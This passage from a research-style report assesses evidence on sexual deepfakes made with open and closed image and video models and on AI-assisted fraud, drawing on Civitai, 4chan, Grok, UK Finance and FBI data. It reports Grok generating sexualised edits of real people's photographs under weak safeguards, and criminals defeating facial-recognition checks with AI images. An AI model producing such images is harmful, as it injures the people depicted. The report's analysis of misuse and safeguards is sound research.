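The shares attributed to the Stable Diffusion family (42.4 per cent of images, or 42.7 in the abstract) and to Wan (66.5 per cent of videos) are also Hive's estimates. For each image, Hive returns a ranked list of models that might have made it, and Cui and colleagues took the first. For each video, they ran Hive on five random frames and used the majority result. They report no test of how often these attributions are right. Taking the top candidate also assigns a model even when Hive's confidence is low, and adapters or later editing may obscure the traces Hive relies on.

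The percentages leave out the 2,363 undressed photographs, which Hive often misclassifies as real. Stable Diffusion and Wan account for a little under half of all 24,105 items. Flux and HunyuanVideo, an open video model from the Chinese company Tencent, bring the total to about 58 per cent. Open models are still the main tools on this measure, but by a smaller margin than in the separate percentages.

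Two other observations support Hive's results. SDXL and Flux were the most common starting points for the 4,216 models that users of the board linked to, according to the files' own descriptions. Most of the videos lasted between 5 and 8 seconds, and Wan's standard examples produce clips of 5.06 seconds, but this is weak support for Wan in particular because other video models have similar defaults.

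Kamachee and colleagues measured the popularity of ten families of open video models by counting search results for their names. Each family had more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face. The searches covered three general and three sexual Reddit forums, Civitai and an archive of Civitai's models. In each cell of the table, the first figure is a model's share of the sexual results and the second is its share of the other results.

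| Model family | Reddit posts | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40% / 16% | 62% / 41% | 94% / 91% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% / 24% | 8% / 9% | No figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% / 9% | 16% / 24% | 5% / 3% |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% / 11% | 6% / 3% | 1% / 6% |

Wan is the only family with a larger share of the sexual results than of the non-sexual ones on all three measures. Kamachee and colleagues also describe the other three families as disproportionately sexual in use, but for each of them this is true on only one measure. Wan accounts for 94 per cent of the sexual videos on Civitai and 91 per cent of the others, so people there seem to use it for all kinds of video.

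The searches cover sexual content in general, most of which may show invented or consenting people. Kamachee and colleagues use it as a stand-in for non-consensual images because searching for those raises legal and ethical problems. The table also compares open models only with one another, not with closed ones. The threads that Medeiros and colleagues analysed contain slightly more mentions of the closed model Grok (1,295) than of Stable Diffusion (1,167). Mentions are a poor measure of use, but they suggest that some of this demand was for closed models even before the Grok episode of late 2025.

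### A few prolific producers

Cui and colleagues describe the board they studied as dependent on a small group of active producers. They identified 61 users who posted under a name and shared at least five sexual deepfakes each. The busiest posted 780. Together the 61 posted 4,981 items, a fifth of the total. Since 91 per cent of posts on the board are anonymous, the remaining four-fifths could come from a few dozen equally active people or from thousands of occasional posters.

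Medeiros and colleagues ran into the same difficulty, because only 4 per cent of comments carried a name. Ten users wrote two-thirds of those. Uploads to Civitai are easier to attribute because every uploader has an account. One user had uploaded 975 celebrity models, nearly 3 per cent of the total, while half of the uploaders had shared just one.

Prolific producers may also affect how many images other people request and make. Requests on the board that Cui and colleagues studied peaked when the busiest producer opened a new thread, and 17 of the 61 producers gave others technical advice. In the other 4chan study, 71 named users started posting images after taking part in other ways, and 40 of them had previously been in contact with someone who shared tools or instructions. That help may have led some of them to start making images, but people who already wanted to make images would also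 have sought it out.

Some producers also choose the victims. Six of the ten busiest producers began their threads with rules about whose pictures they would accept. One refused celebrities, and some asked for the target's name and her relationship to the person making the request. The high share of private people among that board's targets may therefore partly reflect the preferences of a few producers. One person with a good graphics card can also fill requests from many people who cannot run a model themselves, so an open release can lead to far more victims than the number of people able to use it would suggest.

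### From files and posts to people

Cui and colleagues counted 2,700 celebrities by name in about 10,700 items, roughly four items each. They give no such figure for private people, who appear in about 13,400 items. There would be about 6,700 private people if each appears in two items, or about 1,300 if each appears in ten. These counts come from one board over 41 days. Scaling them up to a year would count some people repeatedly and still leave out every other site.

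Download counts are even harder to convert into numbers of pictures, because someone may download an adapter and never use it, or use it to make thousands. Several adapters can also depict the same person. About 850 of the sexual adapters linked on the board depicted only 492 women, so Civitai's 34,439 celebrity models must depict far fewer than 34,439 people.

The largest omissions from these counts are probably images that never reach a public site. Nudification services deliver their pictures privately, and the 4chan threads contain invitations to closed groups on Telegram and Discord. None of the counts would include a fake nude that a boy makes of a classmate and shows to friends on his phone. A survey can reach victims whom forum studies would miss, but it can't identify those who don't know about the images. Many of the private people in the 4chan images may not know, because pictures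 of them rarely leave the thread where they first appear.

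## Comparisons between releases, safeguards and shutdowns

Counts of files and posts don't show what people would have done if a developer had released a different model, or none. Researchers can't run that experiment, but companies sometimes come close to it by changing one thing while much else stays the same. Economists call this a natural experiment. Stability AI, for example, filtered the training data of one version of Stable Diffusion. OpenAI released a closed image generator four months before Stability AI released an open one. xAI gave a closed model a photo-editing feature with weak safeguards. In spring 2025, Civitai banned AI models of real people just as the best-known deepfake forum closed.

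### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI trained the 1.x versions of Stable Diffusion, released between August and October 2022, on barely filtered images from the web. For version 2.0, released that November, it used an automatic filter to remove adult images from the training data. The technical report for SDXL, released in July 2023, gives no details about sexual images in the data, but Kamachee and colleagues think Stability AI had started including them again after users complained about 2.0.

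They counted the variants of each generation on Civitai. The last column follows from their ratios of sexual to other variants.

| Version | Sexual variants | Sexual variants per 100 others | Other variants (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 37,075 | 49 | 76,000 |
| 2.x (filtered) | 186 | 20 | 900 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 69 | 28,000 |

Searches for explicit images followed the same pattern, with 128 results for 2.x and at least 179,345 for 1.x.

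People made 186 sexual variants of 2.x, about 200 times fewer than the 37,075 they made of 1.x. They also made about 80 times fewer variants of every other kind, so most of the drop reflects low demand for 2.x in general. The decline in sexual variants was about two and a half times as large as the decline in other variants.

The filter may also have caused 2.0's general unpopularity. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned 2.0 because it could not make sexual content. If those people were also writing the guides and tools, others would have had a reason to follow them back to 1.x. But another user complained that 2.0 was also poor at celebrities and artists, which a filter for adult images does not obviously explain. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in architecture or in users' tastes may have contributed. The revival with SDXL shows that demand persisted, but it is weaker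 evidence about filtering, because the main sign that SDXL's training data included sexual images is how people used the model.

My best reading of these figures would be that filtering made 2.x less useful for sexual images by an uncertain amount.

The filtering in Stable Diffusion 2.x did not necessarily spare any victims, because anyone who disliked 2.x could keep using 1.x. If the filtered version had come first, those users would have had no earlier version to return to.

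A developer's statement that it filtered its data is not enough either. Alibaba reported in one sentence that it had filtered inappropriate content from all of Wan's training data, yet Wan became the leading open model for sexual video. Alibaba did not reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked for details.

The effects of a release can also last for years. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) collected 23,947 image models, dating from October 2022 to May 2026, that advertised uses that at least one large hosting platform prohibits or restricts. Of the 22,135 that named a base model, 57 per cent came from the Illustrious and Pony families, which other developers derived from SDXL. However, the collection is broad. Three-quarters of the models advertised sexual or nude content, but only 935 advertised the likeness of a real person.

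### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.0

All three generations of Stable Diffusion were open, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of openness. The nearest closed equivalent was DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in April 2022. It turned a typed description into a nearly photorealistic picture, as did Stable Diffusion 1.0, released that August.

OpenAI kept DALL-E 2's weights private. It reported filtering sexual images out of the training data, blocking explicit requests and celebrities' names, checking generated images and suspending suspicious users. For Stable Diffusion, Stability AI relied mainly on a licence it could not enforce and a filter that users could switch off. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people, whereas Stable Diffusion quickly became a standard tool for making them.

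Some of that difference arose because outsiders could modify Stable Diffusion's weights. DreamBooth, a technique released in September 2022, trains an image model to reproduce a particular face from three to five photographs. Hobbyists could apply it to Stable Diffusion, fine-tune the model on pornography and share the result, but they could do none of this with DALL-E 2 without OpenAI's cooperation.

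But the two companies had different safeguards, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of safeguards from those of openness. There is also less evidence about DALL-E 2, because OpenAI's records are private, while Stable Diffusion's users posted models and pictures on public sites. Researchers did later get some sexual images past DALL-E 2's filters.

### Grok, a closed model with weak safeguards

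The case of Grok helps to separate the effects of openness from those of safeguards. On 29 December 2025, users of the social network X gained a Grok feature that let them edit photographs of real people, including to remove their clothes. According to The Independent, X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, which suggests a total of about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) more conservatively estimated that at least 41 per cent, or 1.8 million images, showed sexualised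 women.

The CCDH's total has a sampling error of only about 30,000 either way, based on a sample of 20,000 images. The definition of "sexualised" and the software's mistakes affect the total far more. The total is equivalent to about 11,400 images an hour, well above the 7,751 that a separate analysis found in one hour on 8 January, so the methods must differ. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the CCDH also estimated that 23,000 of the images showed children. That estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so a few dozen misjudged ages would change it considerably. None of these totals counts only non-consensual images, since some pictures may have shown invented people or the users themselves.

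Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, applied a stricter test. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 they sampled about 2 million public conversations with Grok and analysed 50,041 in which it had produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 cases in which a user seemed to have asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. One researcher checked them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of the conversations analysed. Excluding 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94 per cent.

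The fall from 65 per cent to 3 can't be read as the effect of X's restrictions, because the two studies measured different things. The CCDH counted images that looked sexualised, while Fontana and colleagues counted conversations with an explicit request and a compliant reply, and they have no data from before the restrictions. Their result shows that abuse continued afterwards. Many requests were for something short of nudity. Sixty per cent sought more revealing clothing or more bare skin, and 54 per cent a sexualised outfit (one request could do both). A filter that looks only for nakedness would miss many of these. Engadget adds that the separate Grok app reportedly went on undressing real people in images after X introduced its limits. In October 2026 Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation.

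Private individuals made up 22.7 per cent of the targets, slightly behind content creators and celebrities. That share is uncertain because, when Fontana and colleagues checked a sample, their software had assigned the right role to only 52 per cent of targets, and human annotators also struggled to tell private people from content creators. Fontana and colleagues regard 22.7 per cent as conservative, but the errors could have made it too high or too low. If the figure is roughly right, private people were a much smaller share of targets on X than on the 4chan board where they accounted for three-quarters of requests.

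The confirmed cases came from 839 users, nine of whom made a fifth of the requests. X could have prevented many of those requests by suspending the nine accounts, a form of control that the developer of an open model gives up.

### What public posting adds

Someone who makes a sexual deepfake with an open model has to find a tool, obtain a photograph, generate the picture in private and post it. Fontana and colleagues point out that Grok combined these steps. A user could reply to a woman's photograph with an instruction, and the altered picture would appear in the same public thread. She and her followers might see it within minutes, whereas a picture made on a private computer harms her reputation only if somebody shares it.

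Public posting may also help explain why misuse grew so suddenly. In November 2025, before the editing feature arrived, Kamachee and colleagues searched Reddit for mentions of Grok's video generator, which xAI deliberately allowed to make sexual content. The generator accounted for a smaller share of the sexual results than of the other results. Reddit posts about video are an imperfect guide to image editing on X, but xAI evidently tolerated sexual content before the surge. The new editing feature gave users an easy way to alter other people's photographs in front of an audience.

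The same visibility made the abuse easier to measure and, in principle, to stop, because X had the request, the account and the picture in one place. But an earlier audit that Fontana and colleagues cite found that over three weeks X removed none of the images researchers reported as non-consensual nudity, while it quickly removed those they reported as copyright violations.

### Openness or missing safeguards

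The cases so far cover open and closed models with both stronger and weaker safeguards.

| System | Weights | Main safeguards against sexual images | Sexual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | Closed | Filtered data; checks on requests and pictures | No known large-scale abuse |
| Grok on X, to 9 January 2026 | Closed | Weak | 1.8 to 3 million sexualised images, by two estimates |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Open | Filtered data | 186 sexual variants |
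| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Open | A filter that users could switch off | 37,075 sexual variants |

Heavy sexual use goes with weak safeguards among both the closed and the open models. The measures differ too much to tell whether openness or weak safeguards matters more, and each row is a single case with its own peculiarities. Still, Grok shows that keeping weights private is not enough to prevent abuse, and Stable Diffusion 2.x suggests that an open model need not be convenient for abuse.

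Openness matters more after a mistake has been made. X restricted Grok within 16 days, though badly. Nobody could recall Stable Diffusion 1.x, so hosting platforms and the women in the pictures were left to limit the damage.

### Civitai's ban and the copies that survived

Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025 and, in May, banned models that depict real people. It had already prohibited explicit deepfakes, but *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* found that users posted paid requests for them anyway. The new rule was easier to enforce because moderators no longer had to guess how someone intended to use a real person's likeness.

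Users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, which also prohibits sexual content made without consent. The news site 404 Media, which Kamachee and colleagues cite, reported that some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. Still, 5,000 is far fewer than the 34,439 celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai at the end of 2024. Other copies no doubt exist, but a newcomer would have had to look harder for them.

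Wang and colleagues used upload dates to trace part of the migration. On 24 April, the day after Civitai changed its rules, a large batch of its models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content policy. By May 2026 the archive listed 8,318 of the models in the researchers' collection, including 997 that were still available there after Civitai had removed them.

New uploads to Civitai barely changed, falling from 451 in April 2025 to 446 in May. This is poor evidence that the likeness ban failed, because only 4 per cent of the collection advertised a real person's likeness. Wang and colleagues also updated their data as late as May 2026, so the counts for both months probably omit any uploads that Civitai had deleted by then.

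The archive mostly links to files stored elsewhere, and it depends on fewer people than its size suggests. The 3,820 files that Wang and colleagues traced to Hugging Face came from only 424 accounts. Four-fifths of the repositories holding them had a blank description or none, which gives users little to report. If other platforms shared the digital fingerprints of models they have removed, Hugging Face could find such files by checking for matches.

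Kamachee and colleagues argue that incomplete removal is still worthwhile, because many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill. They cite research on piracy in which removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. The analogy is imperfect, because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while a boy who can't find an adapter of a classmate has no lawful substitute. He may give up or use a nudification service instead.

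### After MrDeepFakes closed

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which outlaws publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepFakes, the best-known forum for sexual deepfakes, closed after a service provider cut it off. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined what happened on 4chan and on two forums that the paper calls Website A and Website B.

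A plain before-and-after comparison could mislead, because a whole site may be growing anyway. They therefore built a synthetic control, an artificial comparison made by mixing other pornographic sections of the same site. A computer chooses a weight for each section so that the mix follows the deepfake section as closely as possible before the event. No weight is negative, and together they add up to 1. The estimated effect in week t is then

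effect(t) = Y(t) − [w₁X₁(t) + w₂X₂(t) + …]

where Y is the number of posts in the deepfake section, the Xs are the numbers in the other sections and the ws are the weights. Suppose that the best mix is 60 per cent of one section and 40 per cent of another, and that after the event these receive 1,000 and 500 posts in a week. The method predicts 800 posts in the deepfake section. If it actually receives 1,100, the estimated effect is 300.

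To see whether chance could produce such a gap, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if the event had affected that one instead. They ranked the sections by how much worse the prediction became after the event. If the deepfake section ranks first of 27, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 27, or 0.037.

| Section | Average change in weekly posts | Rank | Probability by luck |
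|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

The rise on Website A equals about half of that section's average weekly posts, and the rise on 4chan about a third. With only ten sections to compare, the p-value for the 4chan result could not have been lower than 0.1, which is weaker evidence than researchers usually accept. Website B's "AI-generated" section includes pictures of people who do not exist, so it is a rough measure of abuse.

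The results are good evidence that activity on these sites did not collapse, but much weaker evidence that the vote or the closure caused it to rise. The two events came a week apart, and the method cannot separate their effects. Activity on Website A had begun to climb in mid-March, around a British deadline for websites to assess their risks from illegal content. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote. A synthetic control made of ordinary pornography cannot account for anything that affected only AI imagery, such as better generators. Alibaba released its Wan 2.1 generator in early 2025, shortly before activity on Website A began to rise.

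The study also did not test the law in full operation, because its data end in September 2025, when the duty on platforms to take images down on request was not yet in force. A study that continued past May 2026 could test whether that duty made a difference.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's own figures cast doubt on their interpretation of the rise as mainly displacement from one site to others. MrDeepFakes had gathered 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, while 4chan and Website A together gained about 4,000 a week. Even if every regular contributor had moved, most of the increase would have had to come from elsewhere, perhaps partly from people who had only watched before.

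MrDeepFakes allowed only deepfakes of celebrities, but many requests on 4chan described girlfriends, wives, colleagues and classmates. If some MrDeepFakes users moved to 4chan, the closure may have exposed private people to users who had previously targeted only celebrities. Post counts cannot show whether this happened, because they do not track individual users across sites.

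## Fraud records and impersonation cases

Fraud leaves few public files for researchers to count, but banks and police record the losses. Their records are fairly reliable on who lost money and how much, but they are poor evidence of which software the fraudsters used.

### Britain's figures for 2025

The most detailed British series is in the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which uses data that 35 banks and payment firms supplied to their trade association, UK Finance. The report separates unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes a payment without the account holder's approval, from authorised fraud, in which the criminal tricks the account holder into paying. In remote banking fraud, a type of unauthorised fraud, a thief gets into an account online, by telephone or through an app.

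| Losses, £ million | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised fraud | 730.4 | 744.2 | 703.4 | −5% |
| Remote banking part | 199.5 | 143.5 | 104.4 | −27% |
| Authorised fraud | 583.2 | 484.0 | 576.4 | +19% |
| Authorised, personal accounts | 505.9 | 399.0 | 500.8 | +26% |
| Authorised, business accounts | 77.4 | 84.9 | 75.6 | −11% |

These figures are consistent with fraud moving from banks to their customers. Banks refund almost all unauthorised fraud, so they have a strong reason to prevent it, and in 2025 they stopped 70p of every £1 that thieves tried to take. A thief who can't get past a bank's security can try persuading the account holder to make the payment instead. Jonathan Frost of BioCatch, quoted in UK Finance's summary of the data, describes criminals as "shifting from hacking systems to manipulating people". BioCatch has an interest in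 this account because it sells software that detects such manipulation. Losses rose for personal accounts but not for business accounts, which also supports this explanation.

The amounts lost support displacement less well. Unauthorised losses fell by £41 million while authorised losses rose by £92 million. Even if the whole £41 million had moved to authorised fraud, it would explain less than half of the rise. Displacement could still explain more than that, because an hour spent deceiving customers may earn more than an hour spent breaking into accounts. But attempted unauthorised fraud, counting both losses and the sums banks blocked, rose by 6 per cent from 2024 to about £2.38 billion, and the number of successful cases rose by 11 per cent. The value of attempts fell only in remote banking, by about 16 per cent to £345 million, so displacement is most plausible there.

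The 2021 figures are another reason for doubt. Authorised losses were slightly higher that year than in 2025, although Stability AI had not yet released Stable Diffusion and few criminals had access to a convincing voice clone. Criminals could therefore steal this much without generative AI. Losses fell for the next two years and began to rise again in 2024, so a comparison with 2023 shows an increase even though losses were still slightly below their 2021 level in 2025.

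Growth in payments can also raise fraud totals. Card fraud fell from 8.4p to 5.7p per £100 spent between 2016 and 2025, although the amount stolen fell by only 4 per cent. Some of the rise in authorised fraud may likewise reflect people making more bank transfers, but UK Finance publishes no such ratio for it.

The line between the two kinds of fraud is also less clear than Frost's description suggests. Criminals commit a lot of unauthorised card fraud by tricking customers into revealing the one-time passcodes their banks send. The customer is deceived here too, but because the criminal makes the payment, the loss counts as unauthorised and the bank usually covers it.

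The pattern continued in the first half of 2026. According to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), authorised losses rose 22 per cent on a year earlier to £316 million, and unauthorised losses fell 2 per cent to £343.5 million. Unauthorised cases also fell, by 17 per cent, so these figures fit the idea that criminals are turning elsewhere better than the 2025 figures do. However, a 22 per cent rise implies authorised losses of about £259 million in the first half of 2025, which leaves about £317 million for the second half. Authorised losses therefore jumped in the middle of 2025 and then stayed level.

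Another British record suggests that attacks on institutions are still growing. Cifas, a fraud-prevention body, received more than 220,000 cases for its National Fraud Database in the first half of 2026, the most for any first half. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes the surge to account takeover and identity fraud, both of which involve getting past an organisation's checks. The database counts cases, not money lost, so cases can rise while losses fall, but the increase is hard to reconcile with a general shift by fraudsters away from institutions.

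The amount stolen also does not show who finally pays. UK Finance reports that victims of authorised fraud got back £354 million in 2025, or 61 per cent of what they had lost. Their remaining losses were about £222 million, only £10 million more than in 2024, so refunds and recovered money covered most of the increase in the amount stolen.

### Impersonation losses fell as voice cloning spread

Impersonation fraud has shrunk in Britain. If open voice models had made it much more profitable, it should have been among the fastest-growing kinds of authorised fraud.

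| Losses by type of scam, £ million | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake police or bank staff | 137.3 | 67.9 | 55.5 |
| Other impersonation | 77.5 | 37.2 | 36.9 |
| Fake chief executive | 12.7 | 11.9 | 5.6 |
| False invoice or changed account details | 56.7 | 43.1 | 41.3 |
| Investment | 171.7 | 158.1 | 221.5 |
| Purchase (goods that never arrive) | 64.1 | 98.7 | 118.1 |
| Advance fee | 32.1 | 35.3 | 58.4 |
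| Romance | 30.9 | 31.8 | 39.2 |

The first four rows cover scams in which the victim means to pay someone genuine and the criminal redirects the money. Total losses from these scams fell from £284 million in 2021 to £139 million in 2025. The latest losses are record lows, as UK Finance says, for every type except fake-chief-executive fraud, which had lower losses in 2020 (£4.8 million). The latest number of fake-chief-executive cases, 197, was the lowest recorded. Cases in which criminals posed as police or bank staff fell by about four-fifths in four years, from 29,406 to 6,016.

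UK Finance attributes the fall in impersonation cases to publicity campaigns and the warnings customers see before they pay. Banks also check whether the name a customer types in matches the name on the receiving account. This check works well against a caller who claims to be from the customer's own bank but gives a stranger's account number. It does much less to protect someone who believes a sham investment firm is genuine, because the name will match. Fraudsters may have moved from impersonation to investment and purchase scams, which also deceive customers, because banks made impersonation harder.

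The British figures are evidence against the claim that cheap voice cloning had caused a visible surge in impersonation losses by 2025. Cloning may still have made a difference, because losses might have fallen further without it.

Telephone banking provides a second test, since some banks verify callers with voice-recognition software that a cloned voice might defeat. Telephone banking losses fell by 53 per cent in 2025, to £7.9 million, the lowest on record. UK Finance still describes the software as effective, though it adds that fewer people now bank by telephone.

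UK Finance's fraud categories could hide some impersonation. They don't separately count callers who pose as a grandson, because UK Finance defines impersonation scams as those in which the criminal claims to be from the police, a bank or another organisation. A fake video of a celebrity recommending a sham investment counts as investment fraud, which is the largest category and one of the fastest-growing. UK Finance says that fraudulent advertisements and social media posts are driving that category, but it doesn't say how many contain synthetic faces or voices. Some of these losses also occurred years before they were recorded, because investors can take that long to realise they have been cheated and UK Finance records a loss only when a bank confirms the fraud.

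Data on where scams begin are equally hard to interpret. Telephone calls and text messages accounted for 45 per cent of authorised losses in 2022 and 28 per cent in 2025, but the share with no known origin grew from 4 to 24 per cent. If losses of unknown origin are excluded, the share from calls and texts fell from 47 to 37 per cent. Business Quarter gives an unadjusted share of 33 per cent for the first half of 2026, so it may have started rising again.

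### Opposite trends in other countries

Anyone in London, Chicago or Singapore can download an open model. If these models were the main influence on fraud, losses should move in roughly the same direction everywhere.

Fraud losses have moved in different directions in different countries. In the United States, people reported losing $798 million to criminals posing as government officials in 2025, nearly twice the $406 million of the year before, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Complaints rose by 87 per cent. Business email compromise, which includes messages from fake executives and suppliers, cost $3.05 billion, 10 per cent more than in 2024. The closest British categories shrank. In Singapore, scam losses fell from more than S$500 million in the first half of 2025 to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026. *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026* (Chua,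 2026) reports that eight in ten victims there still handed over the money themselves, so the fall was mostly in this kind of fraud, which rose in Britain.

The three countries count different things, and reporting habits can change from year to year, but differences this large suggest that local defences and policies affect losses at least as much as the arrival of new models. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that an independent study for Britain's payments regulator concluded that policies on authorised fraud had reduced losses in their first year. This can be true even though UK Finance recorded a rise, because the study assessed the effect of the policies, and other influences were pushing losses up. UK Finance also counts payments abroad, which the refund rules exclude, and losses on these rose by 40 per cent in 2025, to £69.6 million.

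### What the FBI counts as AI-related

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center takes complaints from the public, and its 2025 report was the first to give losses for those that mention AI, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI involved losses of $893 million, or 4.3 per cent of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to all online crime.

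| Type of crime | Losses in complaints that mention AI | All reported losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632m | $8,649m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30m | $3,047m | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $19m | $2,135m | 0.9% |
| Romance and family-emergency scams | $19m | $929m | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | $13m | $363m | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | $7m | $798m | 0.9% |

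Individuals appear to bear nearly all of these losses. Investment fraud accounts for 71 per cent of the total and business email compromise for 3 per cent. The call from a grandchild in trouble is probably the best-known use of voice cloning, but the FBI reports losses of only a little over $5 million from fake family emergencies.

But the label covers any complaint that mentions AI. A complaint about a sham "AI trading" fund would count even if the criminals used only a website and a telephone. The FBI does not say how many complaints are of this kind. Most would be about investment fraud, so the investment fraud figure, the largest in the table, is also the most likely to be inflated.

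The label also misses cases, because victims often can't tell whether AI played a part. A well-written e-mail looks the same whether a person or a model composed it, and someone who believes she spoke to her grandson may never learn what produced the voice. Some victims presumably blame AI when the mimic was human. Others never report the crime, because they are ashamed or expect nothing to come of it.

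The FBI argues that victims often fail to notice AI, citing the gap between the $632 million of AI-related investment losses and the total of more than $8 billion. The gap does not demonstrate this, because it would also exist if most investment fraudsters used no AI, or used it only to translate messages and correct spelling.

Businesses may be especially likely to miss the use of AI in a fraud. An accounts clerk who pays a false invoice has seen only a document, while an investor may have watched a fake celebrity speak. Records of companies' losses are also incomplete in other ways. The FBI's figure for ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, normally leaves out lost business and the cost of repairs, and some victims report no loss at all. Comparing institutions with individuals in these data will therefore tend to make institutions look safer than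 they are.

The FBI assigns every complaint a single type of crime, but its breakdown of AI-related complaints by type adds up to only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million. It leaves out some 8,900 complaints and $95 million without explanation, so the shares in the table could be somewhat too low.

Losses by age give a rough check on whether AI has made fraud fall more heavily on people who are easy to deceive. People aged 60 and over reported $352 million of the AI-related losses, or 39 per cent, compared with 37 per cent of losses from all online crime. The shares are close, so AI does not seem to have concentrated losses further on older people, at least among those who filed complaints.

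Dollar figures understate harm that is not mainly financial. Extortion was the second most common type of AI-related crime, with 1,764 complaints but losses of only $2.9 million. Another 763 complaints concerned harassment or stalking, with losses of $1.4 million. Some of the people who complained may have faced threats to publish fake sexual images, but the FBI does not count those cases separately. It received more than 75,000 reports of sexual extortion in 2025 and does not say how many involved AI-generated pictures.

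These records cannot show a trend in AI-related fraud. The FBI did not record mentions of AI in 2023 or 2024, and once it has several years of data, the numbers may rise simply because people have become quicker to suspect AI. More fundamentally, neither the FBI nor UK Finance records which model an offender used, and no published series of fraud losses separates those involving open models from those involving closed ones.

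### Which tools the offenders used

The best-known individual case is the fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm. In January 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer, about a confidential transaction. He suspected a scam until he joined a video call on which he seemed to recognise several colleagues, all of whom were fakes. He made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about £20 million, more than three times what British banks recorded for all fake-chief-executive fraud in 2025.

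Hong Kong police believed that the criminals had prepared the video in advance from publicly available recordings of the real executives. The police did not publicly identify the software, which could have been an open model or a commercial video tool. The case shows that AI impersonation can cost an institution a lot of money and that an institution can survive the loss. Arup said its financial stability had not been affected.

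Face-swapping has been more useful against individuals. In October 2024 Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over a romance scam that had taken about $46 million from men in several Asian countries. The gang began with text messages, and when a victim wanted to see the woman he thought he was talking to, a member appeared on a video call with a different face. The money went into a fake cryptocurrency platform. The gang could plausibly have used an open tool, since free, open-source programs for changing a face in live video already existed, but criminals could also buy such software ready-made. Most of the work in a scam like this is conversation over weeks or months. UK Finance found that British romance scams involved an average of 9.7 payments per case in 2025, so a convincing face is only one part of what keeps a victim paying.

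The tool is known in only a few cases, including one impersonation of a politician. Shortly before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters received automated calls in a copy of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote. A political consultant had commissioned the recording from a magician, who told reporters that he made it in under 20 minutes for about a dollar with ElevenLabs' voice-cloning service, which uses a closed model. Outside analysts had also traced the audio to ElevenLabs, and the company suspended the account responsible.

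The tools behind later impersonations of officials are less clear. In the summer of 2025, someone used an imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to contact foreign ministers and American politicians. In May and December of that year, the FBI warned the public about messages from people posing as senior officials. The impersonators could have used an open voice model, which would have left no account for a company to suspend, but nobody has publicly established that they did.

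Criminals have also used deepfakes to get past institutions' identity checks. At the briefing where they described the Arup fraud, Hong Kong police said that criminals had used eight stolen identity cards to apply for 90 loans and register 54 bank accounts. The criminals had defeated facial recognition at least 20 times with AI-generated images of the cards' owners. Criminals can later use a false account to collect money from deceived customers, so weak checks at one bank can increase the losses of another bank's customers.

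It is hard to say how often fraudsters use deepfakes to open accounts. In a foreword to *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, BioCatch and the software firm Nasdaq Verafin warn of the practice but give no numbers. The report's closest measure, losses from cards opened in somebody else's name, fell by 17 per cent in 2025, to £16.1 million. That figure covers only cards, so it excludes bank accounts opened to receive stolen money.

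Employers face a similar threat. The FBI describes applicants who disguise their voices in online job interviews, sometimes perhaps with deepfakes, and whose lip movements do not quite match the sound. They generally seem to want access to a company's computer network, which helps explain why the reported losses are small, at almost $13 million. Any damage they do later would be recorded under another heading, and the company may not connect it to the fake applicant.

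### Threat reports from closed providers

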